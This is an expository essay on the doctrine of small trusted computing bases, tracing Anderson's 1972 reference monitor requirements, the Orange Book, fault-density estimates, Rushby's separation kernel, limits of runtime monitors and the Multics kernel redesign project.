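# Small trusted computing bases, commercial operating systems and large neural networks

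## What a trusted computing base is and what the doctrine demands

A trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software in a computer system whose failure could break the system's stated security policy, the rules about who may read, change or use what. Since 1972, one school of computer security has held that people can justifiably trust a TCB only if it is small enough for them to analyse completely. The trusted code in Unix, Linux and Windows nevertheless grew far beyond that size, and most of the world's computing runs on these systems. The question of whether a TCB must be small has returned with AI systems, because their critical component may be a neural network. The network's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, called weights, and nobody knows how to make it small enough to analyse completely.

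An operating system controls a sound card through a device driver, a program written for that hardware. Suppose the driver copies requests from applications into a fixed-size block of memory without checking their length. Anyone who can run a program on the machine can then send an overlong request, overwrite the memory next to the block, and run their own instructions with the driver's powers. How bad this is depends almost entirely on where the driver runs.

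Processors have at least two modes. In user mode, a program can access only the memory that the operating system has assigned to it. In kernel mode, which older texts call supervisor state, code can bypass every software protection. It can read any memory, control the disk directly, or overwrite the routine that checks file permissions. If an attacker exploits a flaw in a sound card driver that runs in kernel mode, the attacker's instructions also run in kernel mode and can read every file on the machine. If the driver runs as an isolated process in user mode, the same flaw gives the attacker control of only the sound card and perhaps a microphone.

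A monolithic kernel runs most of the operating system's services, including drivers, in kernel mode. Linux is the standard example. A microkernel keeps only basic mechanisms in kernel mode, such as switching between processes and passing messages among them, and runs drivers, file systems and network code as isolated processes. Isolating a driver also requires hardware that confines its device, because many devices can write to memory without going through the processor's checks. Even an isolated disk driver can read every file on the disk unless something else encrypts the files first.

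A component is trusted if its failure could break the system's security policy, whether or not anyone has shown that it is reliable. For example, a sound-card driver in a monolithic kernel is trusted with the secrecy of the owner's tax returns because its failure could expose them. A component is trustworthy if someone has shown that it deserves this reliance. Assurance is justified confidence, from analysis, proof or testing, that a system enforces its policy. The doctrine of the small TCB proposes to get assurance by shrinking the trusted part of a system until people can show that it is trustworthy.

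### The three requirements of 1972

The proposal came out of a study for the US Air Force, which wanted users with different security clearances, and some with none, to share one computer and write their own programs on it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's conclusion that commercial systems could not withstand a single malicious user among them. Teams of hired attackers had broken into every system they were known to have tried. Anderson thought such attacks gave little assurance, however. If a team finds flaws and the maker repairs them, nobody knows whether others remain, and if it finds none, nobody knows whether the system is secure.

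What the panel wanted was a design that people could examine exhaustively. Its central idea was the reference monitor, an abstract component that checks every attempt by any program to use any other program, data or device against a list of what the user behind that program may do. One can picture the list as a table with users and their programs down the side, files and devices across the top, and in each cell the permitted operations. For the hardware and software that put this idea into practice, Anderson set three requirements:

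- **Tamperproof.** Nobody can alter the mechanism.
- **Always invoked.** No reference goes around it.
- **Small enough.** People can subject it to "analysis and tests, the completeness of which can be assured".

Each of these properties depends on the others. The mechanism's own code and tables sit in memory, so a program that can write to memory without a check can alter the mechanism. Tamperproofing therefore needs complete invocation. Complete invocation is worthless if an attacker can rewrite the checks. Nobody can know that either property holds in all cases without examining the whole mechanism, so it must be small enough to examine.

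Exempting programs from the check opens a security hole and also enlarges the trusted computing base, which is supposed to be small. Anderson's rule was that if the system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs belong to the security apparatus and must themselves be tamperproof and small enough to analyse.

His worked example was GCOS III, the operating system of the Honeywell 635. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, which is a reference check of a kind. But for input and output the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran in supervisor state, where the hardware suspended that check. So the check was not always invoked. A defender might answer that GCOS III itself was the checking mechanism. In that case the mechanism ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, and nobody could analyse it completely. As for tampering,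 attackers had already got in several times. Anderson thought that a similar criticism applied to every other commercial system on the market. (He counted instructions. Later writers mostly count source lines of code, or SLOC, so his figures do not compare directly with theirs.)

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) explained how systems had got into this state, and the cause was the same as in the driver case. On the machines of the day, an operating-system service that only needed to read its caller's data had to enter supervisor state, which gave it access to everything. The result was a monolithic, fully privileged program of 100,000 instructions or more, every part of which had to be correct.

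The panel proposed special hardware to check every memory reference, a job that might otherwise need a large, slow program. The processor compares each reference with a descriptor, a short record of where a segment of memory begins, how long it is, and whether a given program may read or write it. If the descriptor doesn't allow the reference, the processor stops the program, so the trusted software only has to fill in the descriptors correctly. Anderson therefore expected the security controls to fit into "one hopefully small portion of the operating system code". In 1972 this was a hypothesis, and the panel recommended building a prototype to test it.

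Anderson set no numerical limit on the mechanism's size. The second volume gives two very different standards for how small it must be: small enough to test exhaustively if necessary, and small enough to prove correct. A routine that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, so exhaustive testing is infeasible for almost any real program. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program or a model of it satisfies a written specification, covers all inputs, but only for the properties in the specification.

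### From the reference monitor to the trusted computing base

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave the preference for smallness its best-known name, economy of mechanism, which means keeping the design "as simple and small as possible". Their list of principles also includes complete mediation, which is the same as the "always invoked" requirement. A mechanism either meets or fails the 1972 size requirement, but economy of mechanism sets no limit on size, so a designer can follow it faithfully and still end up with something too big for anyone to analyse.

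The discussion then expanded to the whole trusted computing base. *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* (Nibaldi, 1979), written at the MITRE Corporation for the Defense Department, defined the TCB as all of an operating system's access control mechanisms. These include the security kernel (the hardware and software that implement the reference monitor) and the trusted processes, which are programs outside the kernel that may override its access rules. The paper lists what users and operators need from a TCB: login, changes to a file's classification, network communication, print spooling, startup and shutdown, backup and restore, hardware diagnostics, and the database of users. Most of these are hard to leave out. A backup program, for instance, stores the protection settings along with the data, so a faulty restore can give everyone access to a secret file.

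Nibaldi restated the three requirements as completeness, self-protection and verifiability. For verifiability, she asked designers to minimise the complexity of the TCB's software, first by leaving out every operation "not strictly security-related" and then by having the hardware do as much of the protection as possible. In a footnote, she allowed designers to put other software in the TCB for speed, but discouraged it. She objected more firmly to running untrusted software in the most privileged state alongside the TCB, which is where a sound-card driver runs in a monolithic kernel. Such software can subvert the TCB's controls and make the hardware's separation of states useless. She also recognised the problem of devices that write to memory on their own, and suggested treating them as active parties whose accesses the policy must govern.

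*Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) likewise takes the TCB to be the kernel plus the trusted processes, and its example of a shared printer shows why a kernel needs such processes. The military policy forbids a program to read files classified above its own level and, to stop it leaking what it has read, to write to files below that level. If the files queued for the printer are all classified at the highest level, ordinary users cannot check the progress of their own jobs. So each file keeps its owner's level, and the program that manages the queue runs at the highest level so that it can read them all. After printing a low-level file, the program should delete it, but deleting counts as writing to a file below the program's level, so the kernel blocks it. Either printed files pile up on the disk or somebody gives the program permission to break the rule, in which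 case the secrecy of everything it can read depends on that program too. Rushby (1984), in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, complained that the kernels themselves tended to be large and complex.

### What the Orange Book required

The US Department of Defense (1985) turned this work into a scheme for grading products, the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, usually called the Orange Book. It first issued the criteria in 1983 and reissued them as a standard in December 1985. They drew on earlier material from the National Bureau of Standards and from MITRE, where Nibaldi (1979) had drafted criteria for a system's internal protection mechanisms in *Proposed Technical Evaluation Criteria for Trusted Computer Systems*. The grades run from D, for systems that fail to meet the requirements of any higher grade, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1.

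The department chose the term TCB because it wanted the scheme to include commercial products, even those whose checking mechanism was too large or complex to meet the size requirement. In its usage, a TCB may be a security kernel, a filter in front of a system, or the entire system. Every system therefore has a TCB, and the system's grade depends on what the developer can show about it. The department observed that when a developer had added protection to an existing system, the TCB included most of the system, and its trustworthiness rested on tests that could not be exhaustive for something so complex. It put such systems in the lower classes.

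Smallness becomes a requirement at B3. The summary of that class, which keeps the 1972 wording almost intact, requires the TCB to mediate all accesses, be tamperproof, and "be small enough to be subjected to analysis and tests". Under the detailed clause on system architecture, developers must build the TCB around a complete and "conceptually simple" protection mechanism with precisely defined semantics, and make significant use of layering, abstraction and data hiding. They must also put "significant system engineering" into "minimizing the complexity of the TCB" and into keeping out any module that is "not protection-critical". At B2, one class down, they only have to use the hardware to separate the protection-critical parts from the rest.

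Like economy of mechanism, the architecture clause requires effort toward simplicity but sets no limit on lines of code. The Department of Defense deliberately replaced the panel's criterion of size with complexity, explaining in the rationale that it currently interprets the size requirement as one of sufficiently simple organisation and complexity. This is reasonable, because a long, regular program can be easier to check than a short, tangled one. But evaluators can measure length, while deciding whether a program is "sufficiently simple" requires judgement. The Department also acknowledges in the rationale that confidence becomes harder to obtain as the amount of code in the TCB increases.

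The B3 testing clause is just as pragmatic. It permits testers to find a few correctable implementation flaws but no design flaws, and it requires reasonable confidence that few flaws remain, so a B3 system may still have some. The later edition also softened "tamperproof" somewhat. A list of the changes, *DoD Standard 5200.28*, shows that the clause on design documentation now required developers to explain why the mechanism was "tamper resistant".

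A1 adds nothing to the architecture or the policy of B3. What it adds is analysis:

- The developer writes a formal model of the security policy and proves that it is consistent with its axioms and sufficient to support the policy.
- The developer writes a formal specification of what the TCB does at its top level, and shows that it agrees with the model, by formal techniques where tools for this exist and informally where they do not.
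- The developer shows informally that the hardware, firmware and software agree with the specification.
- The developer searches by formal methods for covert channels, paths by which a program can leak information through shared resources (by filling the disk, say, so that another program notices). Informal methods suffice for channels that work through timing.

Class A1 is accurately named "Verified Design", since it requires proofs about the design but not about the code. In 1979 Nibaldi had described a longer chain of proofs, running from the policy model through the specification and the source program down to the machine code. A1 was the highest class the government defined in detail, and it stopped well short of that, so even an A1 product could contain an ordinary programming error in its most trusted part.

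### Why the boundary depends on the policy

All of this assumes that someone has said what the system is to be secure against. According to the Department of Defense, one can call a system secure only with respect to some specific policy. The list of components in its TCB and any figure for the TCB's size also depend on that policy.

Nibaldi listed four example policies, two about who may see information and two about who may change it, and noted that none specifically dealt with denial of service, the threat that legitimate users cannot get their work done. The Orange Book's stated emphasis is on preventing disclosure. The classical TCB therefore mainly protects secrecy, and its boundary is different under another policy.

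One of her trusted processes, for example, lets a user lower the classification of an extract from a secret document when the extract itself contains nothing secret. If the process releases the wrong paragraph, it breaches secrecy, so it belongs to the TCB for secrecy. An availability policy might require that every user can open the files they are cleared for. Users can still do so if the process crashes, so it lies outside the TCB for availability, provided that the kernel limits how much processor time and memory it can use and that it cannot delete or lock other people's files.

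Rushby described a device in which the difference is reversed and much larger. It sits between a computer and a network and encrypts everything the computer sends. One component handles traffic on the computer's side, an encryption unit scrambles the data, and another component handles the network. The two outer components must also exchange message headers unencrypted, over a bypass around the encryption unit. The policy is that no user data may reach the network unencrypted. The software on the computer's side is too large and complex to verify, and it could send user data down the bypass. The designer therefore puts a small program, the censor, on the bypass to check rigidly that whatever passes looks like a legitimate header. The large component could still hide a few bits in well-formed headers, but the censor can cut the rate of leakage to an acceptable level. With each component in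 its own box and no other wires between them, the censor is the only software on which secrecy depends. If the policy is instead that messages must get through, a crash in any component violates it, so the TCB includes all of that unverified software.

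## The theoretical argument for a small core and its limits

Once a policy has settled which components belong to the TCB, the case for keeping them small rests on four premises:

1. Any fault in the TCB may break the policy.
2. Testing cannot show that no fault remains.
3. Only a complete analysis can show that.
4. People can complete such an analysis only for a small, simple program.

Anyone who accepts all four and wants assurance has to accept a small, simple TCB as well.

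The claim that any fault may break the policy follows almost directly from the definition of a TCB. Many faults are harmless, such as a misspelt error message, but attackers look for the harmful ones, so a fault that ordinary users would almost never trigger can matter immediately. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991), a survey of computer security, adds a rule that makes many TCBs larger than they look. Everything a TCB component depends on is also in the TCB, because the component may not work if any of it fails.

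Anderson argued in 1972 that testing is not enough. Rushby added in 1984 that many flaws in conventional systems are in the design and are infeasible to repair completely.

The claim about the limits of analysis is empirical. It depends on people and their tools, and it can change. In 1991 the National Research Council considered formal proofs of whole systems "only sometimes feasible", because both the specifications and the proofs were hard to write. Better tools let people analyse larger programs completely, so the argument gives no fixed limit in lines of code.

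### How many faults to expect

A program with N lines and an average of d faults per line has an expected dN faults. If each line independently has a small chance d of containing a fault, the chance that no line does is (1 − d)^N, which is approximately exp(−dN).

Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, took 0.5 faults per 1,000 lines as the most optimistic of the published estimates, and doubted that anything as complex as a kernel does so well. At that density the formula gives:

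| Lines of code | Expected faults | Chance of no fault |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 1,400 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 26 million (Linux in 2018) | 13,000 | below 10^−5645 |

A 10,000-line kernel is tiny by commercial standards, but it almost certainly contains at least one fault when its programmers first finish it. If they relied on small size alone, they could write at most 20 lines and still have a 99% chance of a fault-free program.

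The expected numbers of faults don't depend on faults being independent, but the probabilities do. Real faults cluster, because a programmer who misunderstands an interface tends to misuse it everywhere. For the same expected number, clustering makes a fault-free program more likely, so 0.7% is probably too low. Counting every fault is also pessimistic. If only one in a hundred could break the policy, the 10,000-line kernel would have a 95% chance of containing none of those because of its size alone, before anyone had checked a line, while the expected number in Linux would still be 130. But the one-in-a-hundred figure is invented, and even at 95%, the owner of a particular kernel would not know whether it contained such a fault.

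If every fault counts, a small core helps by making it more feasible to remove all the faults it contains. For a 99% chance that none remain in 10,000 lines, the people checking the code can miss only about one fault in 500. In 26 million lines, they can miss only about one in 1.3 million, and they have 2,600 times as much to read. Biggs and colleagues credit the small size of seL4, a microkernel of about 9,000 lines, with making it feasible to prove its code correct.

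Designers keep a TCB small by moving out everything that does not need to be trusted. The National Research Council gives the example of an elevator with a simple brake that stops the car if it exceeds a fixed speed. The software that schedules several elevators and answers calls from different floors may be very complicated, but nobody needs to trust it for safety, because the brake does not depend on it. Similarly, a company's staff can prepare a purchase order in a large word processor if a small trusted program then displays the finished order and asks them to confirm it.

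### Lines of code are a poor measure of complexity

A hundred lines of code with 30 independent yes-or-no decisions have about a billion possible paths, while a 10,000-line table of constants has no branches. Biggs and colleagues themselves list the inherent complexity of the code, the programming language and the development process among the factors that determine fault density, so d varies from program to program. The Department of Defense wrote its B3 requirement in terms of complexity with this difficulty in mind.

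The objection to line counts is sound when comparing two programs of similar length, and it is a good reason not to treat a low count as assurance. It is much weaker for a program of 26 million lines, because someone has to examine those lines even to find out whether they are regular, and a commercial kernel is not regular in the way a table of constants is. A program that large can't be analysed completely however tidy it is, though a short one may also be too tangled.

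### Trusted processes and the separation kernel

A kernel can also be small because its designers have moved security-critical work outside it. Rushby made this criticism in 1981, using the example of a print spooler, a trusted process that needs permission to break the kernel's rules. Because trusted processes belong to the TCB, a proof of the kernel alone is not enough, and Rushby noted that the formal models of the time did not specify what to prove about the kernel and its trusted processes together. The best-known model allowed for trusted processes but included no method for deciding whether a process deserved that trust.

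Rushby's most telling case is the ACCAT Guard, which passed messages between a highly classified system and a less classified one. Messages going up to the more classified system passed freely, but a human officer had to read each message going down and decide whether to release it. The builders used KSOS, a security kernel that let information flow only upwards, so every message going down had to travel through trusted processes built to bypass that rule. Verifying those processes took far more resources than planned, and Rushby could not see how the kernel had contributed to the Guard's security at all.

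He blamed the idea that one central kernel should impose one policy on every component. His alternative starts from a system of physically separate machines. Each user has a private computer with a dedicated line to a shared file server, and there are no other lines between users at different levels. Only the file server has to enforce the rules about who may read what. An added print server may need to delete other people's finished print files, and the file server can offer it exactly that service. Such a specific service is much easier to state and check than a general permission to break the rules.

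Separate machines are expensive, so Rushby proposed a separation kernel, which makes one processor behave like several isolated computers joined by a few fixed communication lines. He called the simulated computers regimes. The kernel doesn't encode the security policy or grant any regime special privileges. It only keeps the regimes apart, except where the designer has provided a channel.

The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment in England had built such a kernel, the Secure User Environment, for a PDP-11/34 minicomputer. It occupied about 5,000 words of memory, including its data. Most of the smallness came from leaving things out:

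- The number of regimes was fixed, and each had a permanent area of memory.
- Each device belonged permanently to one regime, which did its own input and output.
- The designers banned devices from writing to memory on their own, so the kernel did not have to supervise such transfers.
- The kernel did no scheduling. A regime ran until it chose to hand over the processor.

Under this last arrangement, one faulty regime can stop all the others. Rushby considered this a reliability problem rather than a security problem, because the whole machine served a single function. If the security policy also covered availability, every regime would be in the TCB.

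Verifying a separation kernel means showing that its regimes have no channels between them except the intended ones. In Rushby's method, proof of separability, the verifier first cuts the intended channels on paper. If regimes A and B communicate through a shared object X, the verifier replaces X with X1 in A's code and X2 in B's code. If A and B are then completely isolated, X was the only channel between them.

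Isolation is something one can state exactly. Take two regimes, red and black, and write RED(s) and BLACK(s) for what each can see of the whole machine's state s. Suppose the kernel carries out an operation for red that moves the machine from state s to state t. Two equations must hold:

- RED(t) = op(RED(s)), where op is what the same operation would do on a private machine belonging to red.
- BLACK(t) = BLACK(s), so black sees no change.

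Four further conditions cover devices and the order of execution. Red's devices may affect red only in ways that depend on the device's activity and on what red could already see, and other regimes' devices may not affect red at all. The output of red's devices and the choice of red's next operation must also depend only on red's view. Information flow analysis, the established technique, could not handle even the switch from one regime to another. It used only the labels on variables, and because a switch has to save red's registers and load black's, the switch appeared to mix the two. The technique also could not express questions about interrupts, which were a large part of what the kernel did.

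The remedy answers only part of the objection. The file server and the print server are still in the TCB, and the expected number of faults depends on the total amount of trusted code, however the designer divides it. Rushby's own 1984 office analogy shows why such servers usually need trust. In it, an unclassified vault holds 26 folders of different sizes, and a filing clerk records which folders people take. A second clerk, who has secret clearance, may read unclassified folders, so he can fetch the 5th, 14th, 9th, 7th, 13th and 1st smallest in that order. This spells ENIGMA to the filing clerk, who can pass it on to anyone.

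The separation kernel does reduce the amount of code that people have to reason about at one time. They can verify the kernel without knowing the policy, and each server against its own specification. They also have to work out how the servers rely on one another. Rushby admitted that this task looks formidable, but replied that the same interactions exist in a conventional kernel, where they are harder to see. He thought the approach particularly suitable for small, special-purpose systems, and did not claim to have an easy way of securing a general-purpose one.

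### Proving the wrong thing

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong. The National Research Council illustrates this with a traffic light. The policy is that cars must not collide, and the specification is that the light never shows green in two conflicting directions at once. A light that stays red in all directions meets the specification, but drivers lose patience, start to ignore it, and may collide.

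A specification can also rest on a false assumption about what lies underneath the program. Biggs and colleagues describe a flaw in a phone's touchscreen driver. The driver needed access to an internal connection through which an attacker could also replace the phone's firmware or its boot loader, the program that starts the operating system. Neither carried a digital signature, so the phone could not detect the replacement. The attacker's code would then run before the kernel and could compromise even a kernel with a complete proof. The boot loader and the driver that could rewrite it were therefore already part of the TCB, because a TCB includes everything it depends on.

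Keeping the core small partly answers this objection. A small core can have a short specification, and people can compare it with what they want, derive its consequences, or try it on particular scenarios. A large system without a written specification is at least as likely to enforce the wrong policy, and the mistake is harder to notice. But the four premises concern whether a program has faults relative to a given policy, so they provide no assurance that the policy is the right one.

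### Large services outside the kernel

An application on a microkernel still needs to store files, use the network and draw on the screen. If it relies on a file system of many thousands of lines to keep its data secret, that file system is in its TCB, even though it runs in user mode. Biggs and colleagues accept this and treat each application as having its own TCB, made up of the kernel and the services it uses.

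Encryption can take much of this code back out of the trusted computing base. If an application encrypts its files with a key the file system doesn't have, a compromised file system cannot read them. If the application signs the files, it can detect alterations. The same measures protect data from the network software. They don't protect availability, because a file system can still crash and network software can still discard every message. A signature also doesn't show that a file is the latest version.

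The screen is harder to protect, because a person can't read encrypted text. An attacker who controls the display can show the user one thing while the machine does another, so Biggs and colleagues count the display among the services that an attacker must not compromise. The small confirmation program in the purchasing system has the same weakness, because it relies on the software that displays the order. Most existing applications take none of these precautions, because their developers wrote them for monolithic systems, where an application has to trust the whole kernel anyway.

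### What a monitor can enforce

Even a flawless reference monitor cannot enforce every policy. In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, examined mechanisms that watch a program run and stop it when its next step would violate the policy. They include security kernels, firewalls and most other protection in operating systems and hardware. Three facts limit them:

- The monitor sees only the execution in front of it, so the policy must be one that each execution obeys or violates by itself.
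- It cannot see the future, so it has to stop the program at the first violation, even if later steps would have put things right.
- It has to act after a finite number of steps, so every violation must show up at some definite point.

Together these restrict the monitor to enforcing safety properties, which are policies of the form "this never happens", where nothing that follows a violation can undo it. Formally, let G be the set of permitted executions. G is a safety property if, for every execution s outside G, there is some number i such that no continuation of the first i steps of s is in G.

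To enforce the rule that a program never sends a message after reading a file, a monitor needs to remember only whether the program has read a file. If it has, the monitor stops the program when it next tries to send a message. This works only if someone has identified every way the program can send a message, and Schneider warns that some may be buried deep in the system.

No such monitor can enforce the rule that a customer who pays always receives the service. The seller might still deliver after any number of steps, so no step definitely breaks the rule. The monitor can forbid the seller to do anything else before delivering, but if the seller stops, the monitor cannot make it deliver.

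A deadline turns a delivery requirement into a safety property, since failure to deliver within ten seconds is a definite event. A monitor still can't enforce the deadline by stopping the program, because the time will run out anyway. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, therefore distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can block logins for three seconds after a failure because it can prevent a login, but it can't guarantee delivery within three seconds of a request because it can only observe time passing. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, likewise found that Schneider's original class of policies was only an upper bound, since it contains some that no monitor can enforce.

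Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* that a monitor which can also suppress a program's actions or insert its own can enforce some policies that are not safety properties. Such a monitor could hold back the customer's payment until the seller delivers.

The limit makes it hard to enforce secrecy, the main concern of the classical TCB, exactly. Suppose the policy is that a public value must reveal nothing about a secret one. If both are 7 in one execution, that doesn't show whether the policy was violated, because the public value might have been 7 whatever the secret was. Checking the policy requires knowing what would have happened with other secrets, and a monitor observes only one execution. According to Schneider, monitors meant to prevent information flow actually enforce some stricter safety property that implies there is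 none. The ban on sending after reading is an example, and it also blocks messages unrelated to the file. The military ban on writing to lower-level files is similarly strict, which is why some of the trusted processes that Rushby complained about, including the print spooler, were needed.

A proof does not have this limitation, because it can cover every possible execution. Proof of separability, for example, shows that a kernel contains no unintended channels. But no automatic procedure can settle every such question for every program. Hamlen and colleagues show that an analysis that must always finish with a correct yes or no can enforce only mathematically decidable policies. People verifying a kernel have an easier task, because they need a proof for only one program and can design it to make the proof possible.

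## Security kernels built from the 1970s to the early 1990s

The operating systems that customers used in the early 1970s were not designed with proofs in mind. Engineers could either rebuild one of these systems around a small kernel or write a new kernel and run the old system on top of it. The Air Force and its partners tried to rebuild Multics, a Honeywell system that originated at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and let many users share one large computer.

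### Making Multics simple enough to audit

Multics was more secure than its competitors, but two Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, broke into it and published their findings in 1974. They also planted a trap door, a hidden routine that lets an attacker in, on the MIT machine used to develop Multics. Honeywell then shipped the trap door to the Pentagon as part of the system. Karger and Schell recalled in *Thirty Years Later* (2002) that nobody found it until about a year after their report came out, although the report contained a hint. The trap door was harmless as planted, but changing one instruction would have made it dangerous. Karger and Schell had concluded that Multics needed to be rebuilt around a verifiable kernel before it was exposed to hostile users.

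Auditing the existing Multics system was hardly possible. *Final Report of the Multics Kernel Design Project* (Schroeder, Clark and colleagues, 1977) reports that the programs that could compromise security totalled about 54,000 lines, and that perhaps a hundred or more programmers had worked on them. The protection features had also accumulated without any simple underlying model, so even an auditor who understood every line would have had no specification to check the code against.

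The project therefore aimed to produce a supervisor (the privileged core of the operating system) simple enough to audit and a set of security functions that fitted a simple formal model. The Air Force based the model on the military rules against reading above one's level and writing below it, as David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE had formalised them. Honeywell added the necessary labels and checks to Multics. MITRE, and later the research institute SRI, wrote formal specifications for a kernel, while MIT experimented with ways to simplify the supervisor.

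The supervisor was then to be rewritten and certified. The team knew that program proofs could not yet handle anything so large, so they planned to prove some components, have at least two small teams of experts read every statement, trace failures that occurred in normal use, and hire attackers. They hoped this would give more confidence than anyone had ever had in a general-purpose system, but it would still have fallen short of the complete analysis that Anderson had asked for in 1972.

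### The loop between processes and memory

The team defined one module as depending on another if showing that the first works requires assuming that the second works. When the dependencies contain no loops, an auditor can start with the modules that depend on no others and work upwards, one at a time. When there is a loop, the auditor has to understand all the modules in it together. If the difficulty of an audit grows with the square of the amount of code, as the team assumed for illustration, auditing two modules of equal size together takes twice as much work as auditing them separately.

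From a distance the Multics supervisor looked like an orderly stack of modules, but three of them formed a loop:

1. A program refers to a page, a fixed-size block of its memory, that is on disk at the moment. The page control module starts fetching it and calls process control to give the processor to another program in the meantime.
2. Process control needs the other program's saved state. It keeps the states of inactive programs in segments, the larger units into which Multics divided files and memory, so it calls segment control to load the right segment.
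3. The pages of that segment may be on disk too, so segment control relies on page control to fetch them.

Page control therefore worked correctly only if page control worked correctly.

Keeping the state of every program permanently in main memory would have broken the loop, because process control would no longer have needed segments. But main memory was expensive, and a table big enough for the largest number of programs that might run would have wasted much of it the rest of the time.

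The team solved this by splitting process control into two levels. The lower level manages a small, fixed number of virtual processors and always keeps their states in main memory, so it does not use virtual memory. Page control and segment control run on top of it. The upper level runs above them and handles any number of user programs. It stores their states in segments and gives each program a virtual processor when its turn comes. The kernel's own modules keep some virtual processors permanently.

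Earlier proposals for two-level designs had left one problem unsolved. When the lower level detects an event that a user program is waiting for, it has to wake the program, whose state may be on disk. David Reed, one of the MIT researchers, put a message queue in main memory between the two levels, so that the lower level could leave a message and continue. He and a colleague also devised the eventcount, a number that can only increase. A program waits for the number to reach a certain value, and the code that detects the event increases it without having to identify the waiting programs.

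### How disk quotas and other small features complicated the core

Disk quotas caused a less obvious loop. In Multics, a directory could have a quota, which limited the total number of pages in the files below it. A file grew when a program wrote to a page the file had never used, and page control was the first module to detect this, because the page was missing. Before adding the page, page control had to search upward from the file for the nearest directory with a quota, check the limit, and add one to the count.

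A module that moved blocks of memory had to read segment control's tables and follow a chain of directories up through the file system. Segment control could not drop a directory from its table while any file below that directory was in use, because that would have broken the chain.

The repair required changes to the hardware and to the rules for users. An extra bit in each page's record would mark a page that did not exist yet, so that the processor could call a higher-level module, which would check the quota before calling page control. Users would be able to add or remove a directory's quota only while the directory was empty. Each file's quota directory would then never change, and the kernel would not have to search for it every time the file grew.

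Charging for disk space also caused problems. Multics recorded pages of zeros as blank and did not charge for them, so users created large files that were mostly empty. The kernel therefore had to check whether each page contained only zeros before removing it from memory. When a program read a blank page, the kernel had to allocate a real page, at least temporarily, and update the accounts. Reading a file could thus change a record on the other side of a security boundary, which gave programs a covert channel.

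Under the access rules, permission to use a file depended only on that file's own access list, even if the file was inside directories that the user was not allowed to see. MIT wanted the program that follows a path of directory names to run outside the kernel. But if the kernel gave that program accurate responses, the user could find out which hidden directories existed. The solution was for the kernel to return an identifier for any name in a hidden directory, whether or not the name existed, and to refuse access only when the user tried to open the file. Schroeder and colleagues themselves called this interface bizarre.

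Each of these features looked minor to a user, and the team concluded that designers have to consider from the start all the functions they want. Adding resource limits or error recovery later will probably create new dependencies between modules.

### How small the Multics kernel could have become

The team first estimated that all their changes would cut the 54,000 lines to about 26,000. A later, more detailed count of the system MIT was running in June 1977 raised the starting figure to 101,623 source statements. Part of the increase came from counting more services, such as backup. But the trusted code in the innermost part of the supervisor had also grown while the project was looking for ways to shrink it, and its compiled code was 48% larger than in 1974. Developers had added the new security labels, removable disks, a built-in program for repairing the file system, and more tools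 for debugging and measurement.

| Version of the kernel | Source statements | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| Multics in June 1977 | 101,623 | |
| Unneeded code removed and the rest partly restructured | 61,075 | Almost none |
| Simpler interfaces, and devices handled by a separate processor | 44,439 | No directories that users can add to but not otherwise change |
| Access lists also moved out of the kernel | About 38,000 | No certified protection between users with the same clearance and categories |

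About a third of the code removed in the first reduction was code the kernel did not need. Some 8,100 statements were obsolete, many of them kept so that old interfaces would still work, and another 5,900 belonged to a programming-language library and served only programs outside the kernel. A further 14,700 came from the login and accounting service, including network code that was in the kernel only to support it. An MIT prototype had shown that only the part of this service that creates processes and sets their powers had to be trusted, and that the part that talks to users could move out of the kernel.

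Encryption reduces the backup code needed in the kernel. If the kernel encrypts each file before handing it to the programs that write the tapes, those programs can't read it. The kernel would still need about 1,100 statements to deal with the file system, 500 for encryption and 500 for a security officer's tools, for a net saving of 2,300 statements.

The smallest version was small partly because it offered weaker guarantees. It still enforced the military levels and categories, but the lists that let users share files with particular colleagues would have depended on uncertified code. Multics had fewer than 72 categories, so on a system with more users than categories, some users would have had to share a category, and a bug in that code could have exposed their files to each other.

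These totals also left out about 20,000 statements of shared utilities, on the assumption that programmers could easily rewrite the trusted programs to do without them. The separate processor for devices would have needed its own kernel of perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 lines. The team had tested prototypes of only some of the changes.

Schroeder and colleagues nevertheless regarded 38,000 lines as an upper bound, because they expected a fresh design to be smaller. They put the lower bound near 4,000 lines, based on projects then under way to build kernels for Unix, which had less ambitious functions. At the optimistic density of 0.5 faults per 1,000 lines, a newly finished kernel would contain about 19 faults at the upper bound and two at the lower.

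The project achieved more than the line counts show. The team had hoped that redesigning the memory manager would make it much shorter, but most of its operations turned out to be necessary. The team did eliminate paths between pieces of code, so that each operation ran in fewer and better understood circumstances. Several trial versions also revealed bugs and security flaws in the standard system.

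### What the changes cost in speed, and how the project ended

A preliminary version of the new login service ran about 3% slower than the old one. A rewritten page control used 50% more processor time to manage pages, almost entirely because the programmers had replaced assembly language with PL/I, a higher-level language that is easier to audit. The team concluded that a secure system need not be any slower, but this went beyond their evidence. They had built only the lower level of the two-level process manager, and they admitted that their claim about the speed of the two levels together was speculative.

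Van Vleck, one of the Multics developers, was less optimistic in his history *B2 Security Evaluation*. He wrote that the prototypes would have slowed the system noticeably, and that Honeywell lacked the resources to fix this and adopt the new designs, which never became part of the product.

Karger and Schell recount that in August 1976, before the results were in, Air Force Systems Command ordered an end to the Air Force's computer security work, including the Multics project. Schell had started much of this work, and the two describe it as successful, inexpensive by military standards, and widely supported by users in the Army, Navy and Air Force. Van Vleck attributes the order to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, which may have passed it down through Systems Command.

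MIT finished writing up its experiments in 1977. It estimated that a 38,000-line kernel would take about 190 person-months to write, or eight people working for two years. Nobody wrote the kernel, proved that the specifications matched the model, or audited the final code.

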